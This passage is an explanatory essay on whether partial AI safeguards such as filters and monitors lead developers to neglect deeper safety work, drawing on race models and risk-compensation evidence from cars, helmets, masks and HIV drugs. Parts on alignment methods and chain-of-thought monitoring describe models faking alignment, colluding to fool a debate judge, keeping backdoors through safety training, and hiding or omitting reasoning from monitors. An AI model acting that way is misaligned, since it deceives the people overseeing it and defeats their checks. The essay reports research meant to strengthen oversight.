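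Overcompensation is risk compensation by another name.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to examine the three mechanisms. In the model, officials hire guards whenever security seems too low. More guards mean more possible infiltrators, and the chance that any one guard is an infiltrator also rises, because the ability to supervise them doesn't grow with the workforce. Security at first improves, then falls before it reaches the desired level, and officials keep hiring until the budget runs out. Shirking makes this worse. Overcompensation alone doesn't make security backfire, but it makes it easy for a shared failure to do serious harm. The simulation shows that these mechanisms could work as Sagan feared, but not how strong they are at real plants.

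The amount of shirking makes a great difference. In Sagan's illustration, one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each extra guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies every guard's chance by 0.85, or perhaps 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, if the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently.

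| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under Sagan's assumption but much better than one under Bunn's milder assumptions. There was no public data to show whose assumptions were right, and Bunn pointed out that Sagan had not advised against hiring more guards.

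Additional guards can also make each other more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. Bunn expected them to be more likely to fight if there were enough of them to win. With a larger force, a plant can also require two people for any critical task, so that no single traitor can cause a disaster. Similarly, an AI developer with both a monitor and a filter can use one to check whether the other is working.

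Bunn suggested settling the question with mock attacks, which American nuclear facilities already ran using weapons like those in laser tag. However, the guards knew about the tests, and people are less likely to shirk when they know they are being watched. Tests of AI safeguards have a similar problem if both the staff and the model can tell that an attack is a test.

### Whether alignment methods fail together

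Deeper safety work may not supply the independent layers that filters lack. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether the same seven conditions would defeat seven alignment methods. They argue that ten independent methods, each with a 10% chance of failure, would all fail in only one in ten billion cases. If the methods always fail together, the chance remains 10%, ten times the risk of a single method that fails 1% of the time.

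One analysis found that three relatively cheap methods share almost all their weaknesses. The methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, a version that replaces the human ratings with an AI model's, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform it. All three may fail if a model learns early on to fake good behavior, or if it behaves well in training but not in new situations. They also depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. This overlap is unsurprising because each method uses feedback on answers to adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities.

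Other methods look more complementary. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. But the two systems might collude to fool the judge. In representation engineering, researchers look inside a model for patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then change them. This method isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a model that becomes deceptive early enough might learn to trick it. Together the two methods would cover most of the conditions on Dung and Mai's list, though both could still fail if the model generalizes badly from its training. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained using debate.

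Developers might lose performance or spend a great deal on human labor if they use the methods that seem to share the fewest weaknesses with the cheap ones. These methods include Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals, and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to learn. The case for iterated amplification is also less settled than it looks, because it is marked in the paper's table as not prone to deception or collusion but described in the text as possibly prone to both.

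A company that always adds the cheapest available safeguard may buy much the same protection several times and neglect the more expensive work that would cover the remaining gap. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favor methods with weaknesses that few other methods share, even over methods that fail less often. They also suggest that publicly funded projects could develop the expensive methods, since private companies fear falling behind.

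Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. Two methods that are vulnerable to the same condition won't necessarily both fail every time it occurs, so the overlap in weaknesses doesn't give a numerical correlation between their failures. But Dung and Mai do cite some experimental evidence of shared failure, from a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The models in that study had a "backdoor", meaning that they misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. A combination of human feedback, training on good examples and adversarial training could fail to remove the backdoor.

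Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety tests and release rules, but they consider these promising additions because such measures work so differently from alignment training. Their results therefore support combining alignment work with a filter or a monitor much more than they support combining similar methods.

### A layer that is getting weaker

One of the most useful safeguards at present is monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they act or answer. Another AI model can read this reasoning and look for signs that the first is planning something harmful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it would miss some misbehavior and that developers could lose it through their own design decisions.

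In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before release, reported that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight and that other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

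OpenAI's researchers expect chain-of-thought monitoring to keep getting weaker as models improve, even though the company calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make monitoring harder, though neither is a perfect measure of how easy a model is to monitor. The first is solving problems without writing down the reasoning, which improves as models get better at predicting text. The second is controlling what the written reasoning reveals, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models.

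Weakening one safeguard can greatly weaken a safety plan, even if the other layers stay the same. Suppose a plan relies on three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions, so 0.1% get past all three. One of them is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. If the monitor starts to miss 50%, the share that gets past all three rises to 0.5%. If the reasoning no longer contains anything useful to the monitor, the share rises to 1%, ten times what the plan assumed.

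Losing written reasoning could weaken several other layers at once, because developers can also use it to examine a model before release and to investigate incidents. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. Existing methods largely worked well for the models of the time, but developers don't routinely track many of the properties these methods depend on, so some of the deterioration could go unnoticed. The experts disagreed about whether it would be enough to watch only a model's actions and block or reverse suspicious ones to prevent harm.

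Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its final output. The training improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor, a practice that Google DeepMind warns may teach models to hide bad behavior. It is less clear whether the repair would last in the most capable models, since they are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down.

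A developer that counts on visible reasoning has to measure it again for each new model, because a good result for the last one may no longer hold. It also needs to decide in advance what to do if the result is poor. Dung and Mai suggest keeping other methods in reserve for when conditions change. A developer with no adequate replacement would instead have to give the model less access or delay its release.

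## The case that competition sets the level of safety work

A developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Some economists think this pressure determines how much deeper safety work developers do, and that filters and monitors have little effect on the amount. On this view, a company that scrapped its filter would spend the savings on building a stronger model sooner and none of them on alignment research.

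### Harm to others and the race with rivals

Developers have two main reasons to do too little safety work. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, and a developer that takes more care may lose ground to competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that AI startups have to worry about staying in business, which probably leads them to take even less care over rare but extreme risks.

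In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the two reasons. Gan models three labs developing AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. If the labs race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If a common rule held them all to the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

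Ending the contest for first place would close over 90% of the gap between those two risks if each lab still ignored the danger it created for the others. It would close less of the gap if Gan first made the labs take account of that danger, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed, including the gain from beating its rivals, were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be made, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%.

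These figures illustrate the argument rather than measure real companies. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. Gan also fixes safety research at 5% of compute, so the labs can't cut it. The model is therefore about a different kind of deeper work, the willingness to slow down. In the model, slowing down matters more than safety research. Making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

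Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan thinks the audits may reduce risk without slowing the race, because each lab would still gain as much by going faster.

### Why more companies may mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company chooses how to divide limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to be first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. Being first is extremely valuable, but a catastrophe would hurt every company, whoever caused it.

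As more companies join the race, each shifts some of its spending from safety to speed. A simpler race shows why. Suppose a company's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed. If one of two equal companies spends 1% more on speed, its chance of winning rises by only about 0.5%, because it has also raised the total. With ten equal companies, the same 1% raises its chance by about 0.9%, because each company is a much smaller part of the total. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe equals the share of its budget that the winner spent on speed, and that companies care only about winning without a catastrophe. Two companies would then each spend 67% of their budgets on safety, three would spend 60% and ten would spend 53%.

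Companies may even race when they would all prefer that nobody built AGI. Suppose the winner gains $100 billion if all goes well, a catastrophe costs each company $100 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 25% however many take part. With two equal companies, each expects to gain $12.5 billion. With five, each expects to lose $10 billion, because it has only a one-in-five chance of winning but bears the full cost of a catastrophe. All five still keep racing, because a company that dropped out would expect to lose $25 billion while the others carried on without it.

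Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use "critical market size" for the number of companies at which AGI stops being worthwhile for those companies, which is three in the example. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of companies. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can improve safety when there are few companies, because each can invest more in both speed and safety. Above the critical size, extra resources make catastrophe more likely.

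By the same reasoning, a company competing with many others would probably put the savings from removing an expensive filter or monitor into speed. A company with only a few rivals might spend some of the savings on deeper safety work. The claim that removing a filter would free no resources for deeper work is therefore most plausible when many companies are competing.

In the model, a company could also slow its rivals by convincingly promising to slow down itself. Gan is less hopeful, finding that rivals slow only part of the way. Rivals also need to know that the promise is being kept. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies eventually stop if each can immediately see the other stop, but may race until disaster if each finds out only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026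 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Such statements are weak evidence, since executives have an obvious reason to blame their rivals.

### When competition encourages safety work

Competition can also make companies do more safety work. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one developer that sells model access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that want chatbots for their customers. The developer chooses how much safety training to do and then negotiates fees with the agencies. Each agency can add its own training. If its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. The developer doesn't bear these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

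An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. This gives each agency a reason to do more safety training than would maximize the agencies' combined profits, because customers who switch add little to that total. Tsoy finds that competition encourages safety investment relative to that jointly profitable level, which doesn't mean that every additional competitor makes chatbots safer.

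The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies with moderately similar services. It assumes that doubling the safety data halves the accidents and that the agencies still do some training themselves. The safety level with two agencies is set at 100.

| Number of agencies | Safety level each agency chooses | Level that maximizes combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

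With ten agencies, each chooses twice the jointly profitable level of safety work, but a third less than it would with two, because it has fewer sales and so gains less by preventing accidents. In a large enough market the level can rise again, because the developer's training benefits every agency and the developer has more agencies to charge. But the developer may still do too little, because its fees don't cover the full benefit. If it charges subscriptions and has the same bargaining power as the agencies, it takes account of only half the benefit.

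The Chicago model and Tsoy's reach such different conclusions because they make different assumptions:

| | Race to AGI | Market for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Every company, whoever caused it | The deployer whose chatbot failed |
| What companies compete for | Being first | Sales |
| What they give up for safety | Speed | Money for data and training |
| What goes wrong | A catastrophe | Smaller errors, such as toxic replies or bad advice |

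The most important difference is who bears the harm. An agency keeps much of the benefit of preventing an accident, but when a company prevents a catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to others. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that no company can use AI to drive its competitors out of business. Both models could therefore be right about the same developer, which might work hard to prevent offensive replies that put off customers but neglect a rare failure that would hurt everyone.

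### The safety tax

The pressure to cut safety work also depends on how much performance a developer has to give up to make its system safe. Researchers call this the safety tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer with better performance is more likely to win the race, while safety makes a disaster less likely. For each developer:

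performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. The safety tax depends on θ. If θ is zero, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. The higher θ is, the more safety work a capable system needs.

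Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that four times the compute gives twice the result. A developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. When compute becomes cheaper, the developer buys four times as much for both safety and performance, and performance doubles. If θ is 0, the odds of avoiding a disaster also double, which raises the chance to 95%. If θ is 1, the chance stays at 90%, and if θ is 2, it falls to 82%.

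In the last case, the developer could stay as safe as before by putting more of the new compute into safety, but it would then fall behind any rival that didn't. Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. This pattern held when they solved the model for many different values, but they did not prove it mathematically.

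Safety also depends on how close the rivals are. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, explains that safety tends to be highest when one developer has an overwhelming lead. It is lower when the developers are evenly matched, and can be especially low when one is slightly ahead, because the one behind may cut safety to catch up. For the same reason, a modest subsidy to the more careful developer can make a disaster more likely.

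Cheaper compute helps with both performance and safety, so developers naturally use some of it for performance. But they may also pursue performance when only safety becomes cheaper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and others, in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems. A developer could use it to make its planned system safer, or to build a more capable system at the same level of risk as before. If the developer fears that its rivals will build more capable systems, it has a strong reason to do so too, and competition can cancel the whole safety benefit.

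This is risk compensation, and Modeling Cooperation thinks competition often strengthens it. The exception is a developer already close to its ceiling, as with the single lab in *Notes on risk compensation*.

### How people respond to a rival

These models all assume that developers respond to incentives in a calculated way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired 338 participants and had them repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the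 last.

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Their opponent's last choice did seem to matter. In the fullest analysis, the odds that someone chose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so, other things being equal.

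The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safe development, the player who was ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them. The game isolates the effect of a rival, because an unsafe choice put only the player's own winnings at risk. But it had no equivalent of a filter, so it can't show whether partial safeguards displace deeper work.

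### Telling competition from displacement

If competition sets the level of deeper safety work, that work should fall when a developer's rivals catch up or pull ahead, whether or not the developer has added a partial safeguard. If partial safeguards displace deeper work, that work should fall after the developer adopts one, even if its rivals have done nothing new.

| Event | Deeper work if only competition matters | Deeper work if only displacement matters |
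|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a stronger model | Falls | Stays the same |
| The developer adds a filter | Stays the same | Falls |
| The developer removes the filter | Stays the same | Recovers |
| A common rule slows every developer | Rises | Stays the same |

Competitive pressure and new safeguards often arrive together. A developer might rush to release a model because a rival has just released one, and add a filter to make the release possible. If its alignment team then shrinks, either competition or risk compensation could be the cause. Better evidence would come from a law that made developers add filters on a fixed date, or from a rival's surprise release when nobody was introducing new safeguards.

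Both explanations can also be true at once, as in Tsoy's model. Suppose market conditions lead each travel agency to aim for a total safety level of 100. If the developer's training provides 30, the agency adds 70. If the developer raises its contribution to 60, the agency adds only 40, and customers are no safer. Competition helps set the total, and the developer's work displaces some of the agency's. A filter could displace deeper work in the same way if it counted towards the same target.

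Competition may shrink a developer's safety budget while a partial safeguard takes up more of what remains. Suppose a developer spends 20% of its budget on safety, all of it on deeper work. When a rival catches up, the developer cuts safety spending to 12% and uses 4 of those 12 percentage points for a filter it can finish before the next release. Deeper work has fallen from 20% to 8%. The cut made in response to the rival accounts for 8 points of that fall, and the filter accounts for the other 4.

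If the developer scrapped the filter, it might return those 4 points to deeper work or spend them on speed. Removing the filter would free nothing for deeper work only if all 4 points went to speed. A rule that slowed every developer might restore the other 8 points, but the developer could still spend them on more filters.

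## Whether protected people take more risk

It is hard to test how a filter changes an AI developer's decisions, because there are few developers and outsiders rarely see their budgets. Drivers are easier to study because there are millions of them, police record their crashes, and researchers can give some of them better brakes and see whether they drive differently. Researchers have also looked for risk compensation in cyclists, mask wearers and people who take drugs to prevent HIV.

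### Car safety rules and seat belts

By 1975, engineering studies implied that US highway deaths would have been 20% higher without legally required safety devices. Peltzman tested this by estimating how deaths had varied with income, alcohol, speed and other factors before regulation, then projecting how many people would have died without the new rules. The projected death rate was no higher than the actual one. *The effects of automobile safety regulation* concludes that the offset of the devices' benefit was "virtually complete", with fewer deaths in cars but more among pedestrians. Peltzman's offset also includes the effect of safety devices that people would have wanted without regulation, so not all of it was risk compensation.

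The result depended heavily on the projection. Robertson (1977) objected in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that Peltzman had combined deaths he should have separated and used poor proxies for some factors. With those problems corrected, the same model indicated that regulation had saved lives and not affected pedestrian deaths. Peltzman put the point more cautiously in his December 1975 monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

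Crandall and Graham reached their much smaller estimate with data up to 1981 and a model that allowed for more factors, such as car weight and truck traffic. In the research review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Vrolix (2006) explains that the signs of compensation were extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

Seat belt laws offered a better test, because they took effect on known dates. After Britain's law of January 1983, Harvey and Durbin found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. Graham and William Evans later studied data from all 50 American states between 1975 and 1987 and found that belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver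 for something else, deaths rose by about 9% among pedestrians and 14% among cyclists. A 9% rise in pedestrian deaths would cancel an 8% fall in occupant deaths only if the two groups had roughly similar numbers of deaths to begin with.

If drivers did cause those extra deaths by driving less carefully, they were still protected by their seat belts but shifted some of the danger to people without them. An AI developer could do the same, since a filter may protect it from lawsuits while a wider release exposes the public to other risks.

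Streff and Geller had people drive go-carts, and those who put on a seat belt after first driving without one went faster. Janssen took drivers along 105 km of Dutch motorway and found that people who didn't normally wear a belt drove faster when made to wear one. In a follow-up, new belt wearers still drove faster and were more inclined to follow other cars closely. Experiments like these show a change in behavior much more directly than death rates do, but they can't show whether the change caused any deaths.

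### Better brakes and warning systems

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. In a trial lasting several years, Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed Munich taxi drivers whose cars were identical except that some had anti-lock brakes. According to Vrolix, the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. They had slightly more accidents, but the difference could have been due to chance. One year of company records showed no difference in the number or severity of accidents, though the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads.

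The trial is good evidence that the drivers changed how they drove. It is weaker evidence of how much of the brakes' benefit this change offset, because that depends on how many accidents the brakes would have prevented if the drivers had not changed. Vrolix's account is also second-hand, and one of its two sources is Gerald Wilde, a psychologist whose theory the results appeared to support.

Sagberg and colleagues found a similar change when they filmed taxis on the road between Oslo and its airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for taxis without them. At 80 km/h, that is about 13 metres closer.

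A safeguard can also lose its benefit without anybody taking more risk. Evans and Gerrish studied two-car crashes in five American states. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stopped faster than the cars following them could. The net effect was close to zero. An AI filter might similarly move harm rather than prevent it if the attackers it blocks switch to another company's model. On dry roads, however, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to run into a moving car ahead, which suggests that their drivers were going faster or following more closely.

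Drivers may also pay less attention. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. In a simulator study by Stanton and colleagues, drivers using it went no faster and followed no more closely than usual, but four of the twelve crashed when the system failed. This is closer to displacement than to risk compensation, since the drivers had let the system replace some of their attention. Staff who rely on an AI monitor to flag dangerous behavior could likewise become less watchful.

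*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched Israel's speeding tickets for 2018 with records of 2.6 million cars, grouped into 6,318 models. It examined systems that warn drivers when they leave their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian. Models with one of these systems had about 11% to 14% more speeding tickets, after adjustment for mileage, the number of cars and the type of car.

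The researchers then used parking tickets as a sign of a general tendency to break rules. They found that safety systems were associated with more speeding only among car models that also had parking tickets. The systems may encourage people who already drive badly to speed, with little effect on anyone else. But Vertlib and colleagues had no data on individual drivers, so they couldn't tell whether anybody sped up after getting a safer car. The analysis also didn't adjust for engine power, and people who like to drive fast may buy models that happen to have more safety equipment.

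Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found in 1995 that drivers with airbags were more aggressive and put others at greater risk. In 2003 Harless and Hoffer attributed the apparent effect to the kind of people who had chosen cars with airbags. Comparing AI companies that have filters with those that don't would raise the same problem, because a company planning a riskier release has more reason to add a filter.

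### Compensation and homeostasis

Wilde, whose account of the Munich trial Vrolix used, had a much stronger theory than risk compensation. He called it risk homeostasis, by analogy with how the body keeps its temperature steady. The theory is that people have a target level of risk, and take more risks when they feel safer than the target and fewer when they feel less safe. Wilde therefore expected a safety measure to have no lasting effect on accidents unless it changed how much risk people wanted to take.

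Risk compensation, by contrast, can be of any size. A driver who responds to better brakes by going 2 km/h faster has compensated, even if almost all the benefit remains. Homeostasis predicts an offset share of about 100% in the long run, while compensation predicts only that the share is above zero. The AI lab in Trammell's model can also produce a 100% offset, but it has no target level of risk.

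Supporters of risk homeostasis often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Traffic deaths fell sharply, then accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. This suggests that people drive more carefully when the road seems dangerous. But the switch gave drivers no lasting protection, so it can't show that they would offset the benefit of a seat belt by driving less carefully.

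The theory is also hard to test, because Wilde didn't explain how to measure the target. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, points out that if accidents fall and stay down, supporters can always say that the target must have changed. Masliah concludes that people adapt to safety measures, but that this usually reduces the benefit rather than eliminating it.

### Bicycle helmets

*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) tested whether people take more risk when wearing a helmet, even if it can't protect them. Gamble and Walker told 80 adults that a device would track their eye movements, and attached it to a bicycle helmet for 39 of them and a baseball cap for the rest. The participants then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned pretend money. They could stop and keep the money at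 any time, but lost it if the balloon burst. On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets pressed the button 40 times on average and people in caps 31 times. The helmet group also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking.

The difference was unlikely to be chance, but the experiment was small and nobody could be hurt. The extra risk also may not have been a mistake. The balloons burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses. If every point was equally likely, a player would earn the most on average by stopping at 64, so the people in helmets were probably playing better.

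Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people think of safety without realizing it. That would differ from ordinary risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they know they are protected. If it also happened outside the laboratory, a safeguard against one danger could make people bolder about other dangers it does not prevent.

An earlier experiment gave a different result. Fyhri and Phillips had people ride real bicycles downhill with and without helmets. Regular helmet users rode more cautiously without one, but people who didn't normally wear a helmet rode no faster with one. This distinction matters for policy because a helmet law mainly affects people who don't already wear one.

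Other research on helmets is also mixed. Vertlib and colleagues cite one study that found no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women didn't. They also cite a 2018 review by Høye, which pooled many studies and found that helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any harmful effects. Radun and colleagues went further that year, calling risk compensation from bicycle helmets "a false conclusion" in the title of their review. Some cyclists may compensate in some circumstances, but this evidence gives little reason to think that doing so cancels the helmet's benefit.

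### Face masks

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some officials and scientists worried that masks would make people careless about other precautions. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from American phones to compare the two weeks before and after states and counties began to require masks. Under a mandate, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and visited restaurants more often. The researchers allowed for case numbers, weather, business reopenings and people's growing tiredness of staying at home.

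Officials often introduced several policies at about the same time, which made their effects hard to separate. When Yan and colleagues compared neighboring states, most pairs supported their conclusion but some showed the opposite. They also couldn't say whether the mandates increased or reduced infections overall. To avoid a net increase in infections, a mask mandate would have to prevent at least as many as the lost time at home would have. As a rough benchmark, Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which a similar change in time at home cut swine flu cases by about 10%. The figure may be higher for COVID-19, which spreads more easily.

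Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023), in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, measured how much closer people come to someone wearing a mask and how much of the mask's protection this uses up. In the summer of 2021, they asked more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris for directions, sometimes wearing a mask and sometimes not. The person asking stood one metre away and then kept still, while an observer recorded how close the pedestrian came. Pedestrians came 1 to 4 cm closer if the person asking wore a mask, and 4 to 15 cm closer if they thought the mask made infection less likely. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, participants chose to stand 12% to 18% closer to a masked character, but those whose sense of the risk didn't change came no closer.

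The researchers then asked whether standing closer could cancel the benefit of the mask. They made the case as unfavorable to the mask as they could, assuming that it only halved the risk and that people who already stood unusually close moved another 15 cm closer. Moving that much closer would have had to double the risk of infection to cancel the benefit, and it didn't for men or women of any age group. The result depends on an assumed curve for how risk falls with distance, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate how much of a safeguard's benefit people give up.

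*Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. The table shows the results for the most studied behaviors.

| Behavior and type of study | Studies | Riskier with masks | Riskier only in some situations | No riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a distance, laboratory experiments | 13 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
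| Keeping a distance, field experiments | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Staying at home, before-and-after or regional comparisons | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In most of the laboratory experiments, people stated their preferred distance from a character on a screen, with no risk of infection. The field experiments involved real strangers and a real disease, and most participants didn't know they were in a study. That probably makes the field experiments a better guide to everyday behavior, although the large Paris experiment, which came out after the review's searches, found that people came closer.

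One laboratory study also compared people's choices with the distance they would normally keep. Participants stood at about their normal distance from someone in a mask and further away from someone without one, so the masks had only removed a reason for extra caution, not made people reckless. An AI company that releases a model after adding a filter may likewise be returning to its usual practice after a period of unusual restraint.

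Millest and colleagues found no sign that masks led people to wash their hands less, and people in masks generally touched their faces less often. But one survey found that people who took more personal precautions, including wearing masks, also went out more, and that this was linked to a belief that one precaution could safely replace another. A manager who believed that filters could safely replace alignment research might well cut the research.

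### Drugs that prevent HIV

People at high risk of HIV can take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that prevents infection. Some doctors and officials feared that PrEP users would stop using condoms. Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019) argue in *Give PrEP a chance* that researchers should stop thinking about this as risk compensation. They say the idea has long been used to justify withholding protection from people who need it, and that it often carries a moral judgment about sex.

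They also object that researchers often treat any change in sexual behavior as proof of compensation. One review of trials found that PrEP protected people against HIV and found no evidence of riskier behavior. A review of PrEP use outside the original trials found signs of less condom use, perhaps only among men who already had sex without condoms. Other sexually transmitted infections have risen among PrEP users, but they are also tested more often, which finds infections that doctors would otherwise have missed. A conclusive trial would need one group to believe that the drug worked and another to believe that it didn't, which would be unethical.

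The disagreement is partly about what to count. Rojas Castro and colleagues would look for evidence of compensation in a drop in PrEP's effectiveness against HIV. But if someone gives up condoms because of PrEP, one protection has displaced another, even if that person's risk of HIV still falls. Condoms also protect against several infections that PrEP doesn't prevent, and an offset share for HIV alone would leave out that lost protection. Similarly, if an AI developer replaced some of its alignment research with a filter for questions about biological weapons, the number of dangerous answers about biology might fall while other risks grew.

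### When people compensate

Vrolix sets out four conditions for risk compensation that the injury researcher James Hedlund proposed in a lecture published in 2000. A person is unlikely to compensate for a safety measure if they don't notice it, it doesn't affect them, they have no motive to change their behavior, or someone tightly controls what they do.

An AI developer notices its own filter because it paid for and tested it. It may not notice protection that others provide, such as better security at the companies that use its models. Gamble and Walker think that people can respond to a safety device without being aware of it. Risk compensation by an AI developer would not require this, because the people who approve a model's release have a report on the filter.

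Whether the filter affects the developer depends on which risk it reduces. A developer will notice the benefit of a filter that prevents lawsuits or embarrassing replies. It may care less about one that makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, since most of the harm would fall on other people. But even that filter affects the developer if it lets a model meet the company's own release rules. That may have happened in 2025, when tests for biological risks were inconclusive and several companies added safeguards and released their models.

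Developers usually have a strong commercial motive to take more risk, unless they are already going as fast as they can. They also have considerable freedom to do so wherever they write their own release rules. Hedlund thought drivers had similar freedom, because police don't enforce most traffic laws rigorously. A regulator or an independent board that can refuse a release would take away some of the developers' freedom. Of the four conditions, this is probably the easiest for outsiders to change, since they can hardly stop a company from noticing its filter or wanting to make money.

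All four conditions can therefore hold for an AI developer, especially one that has been holding back a model because of a risk that the filter reduces. But Hedlund's rules describe when compensation is unlikely, so meeting all four conditions doesn't show that compensation will happen or how large it will be.

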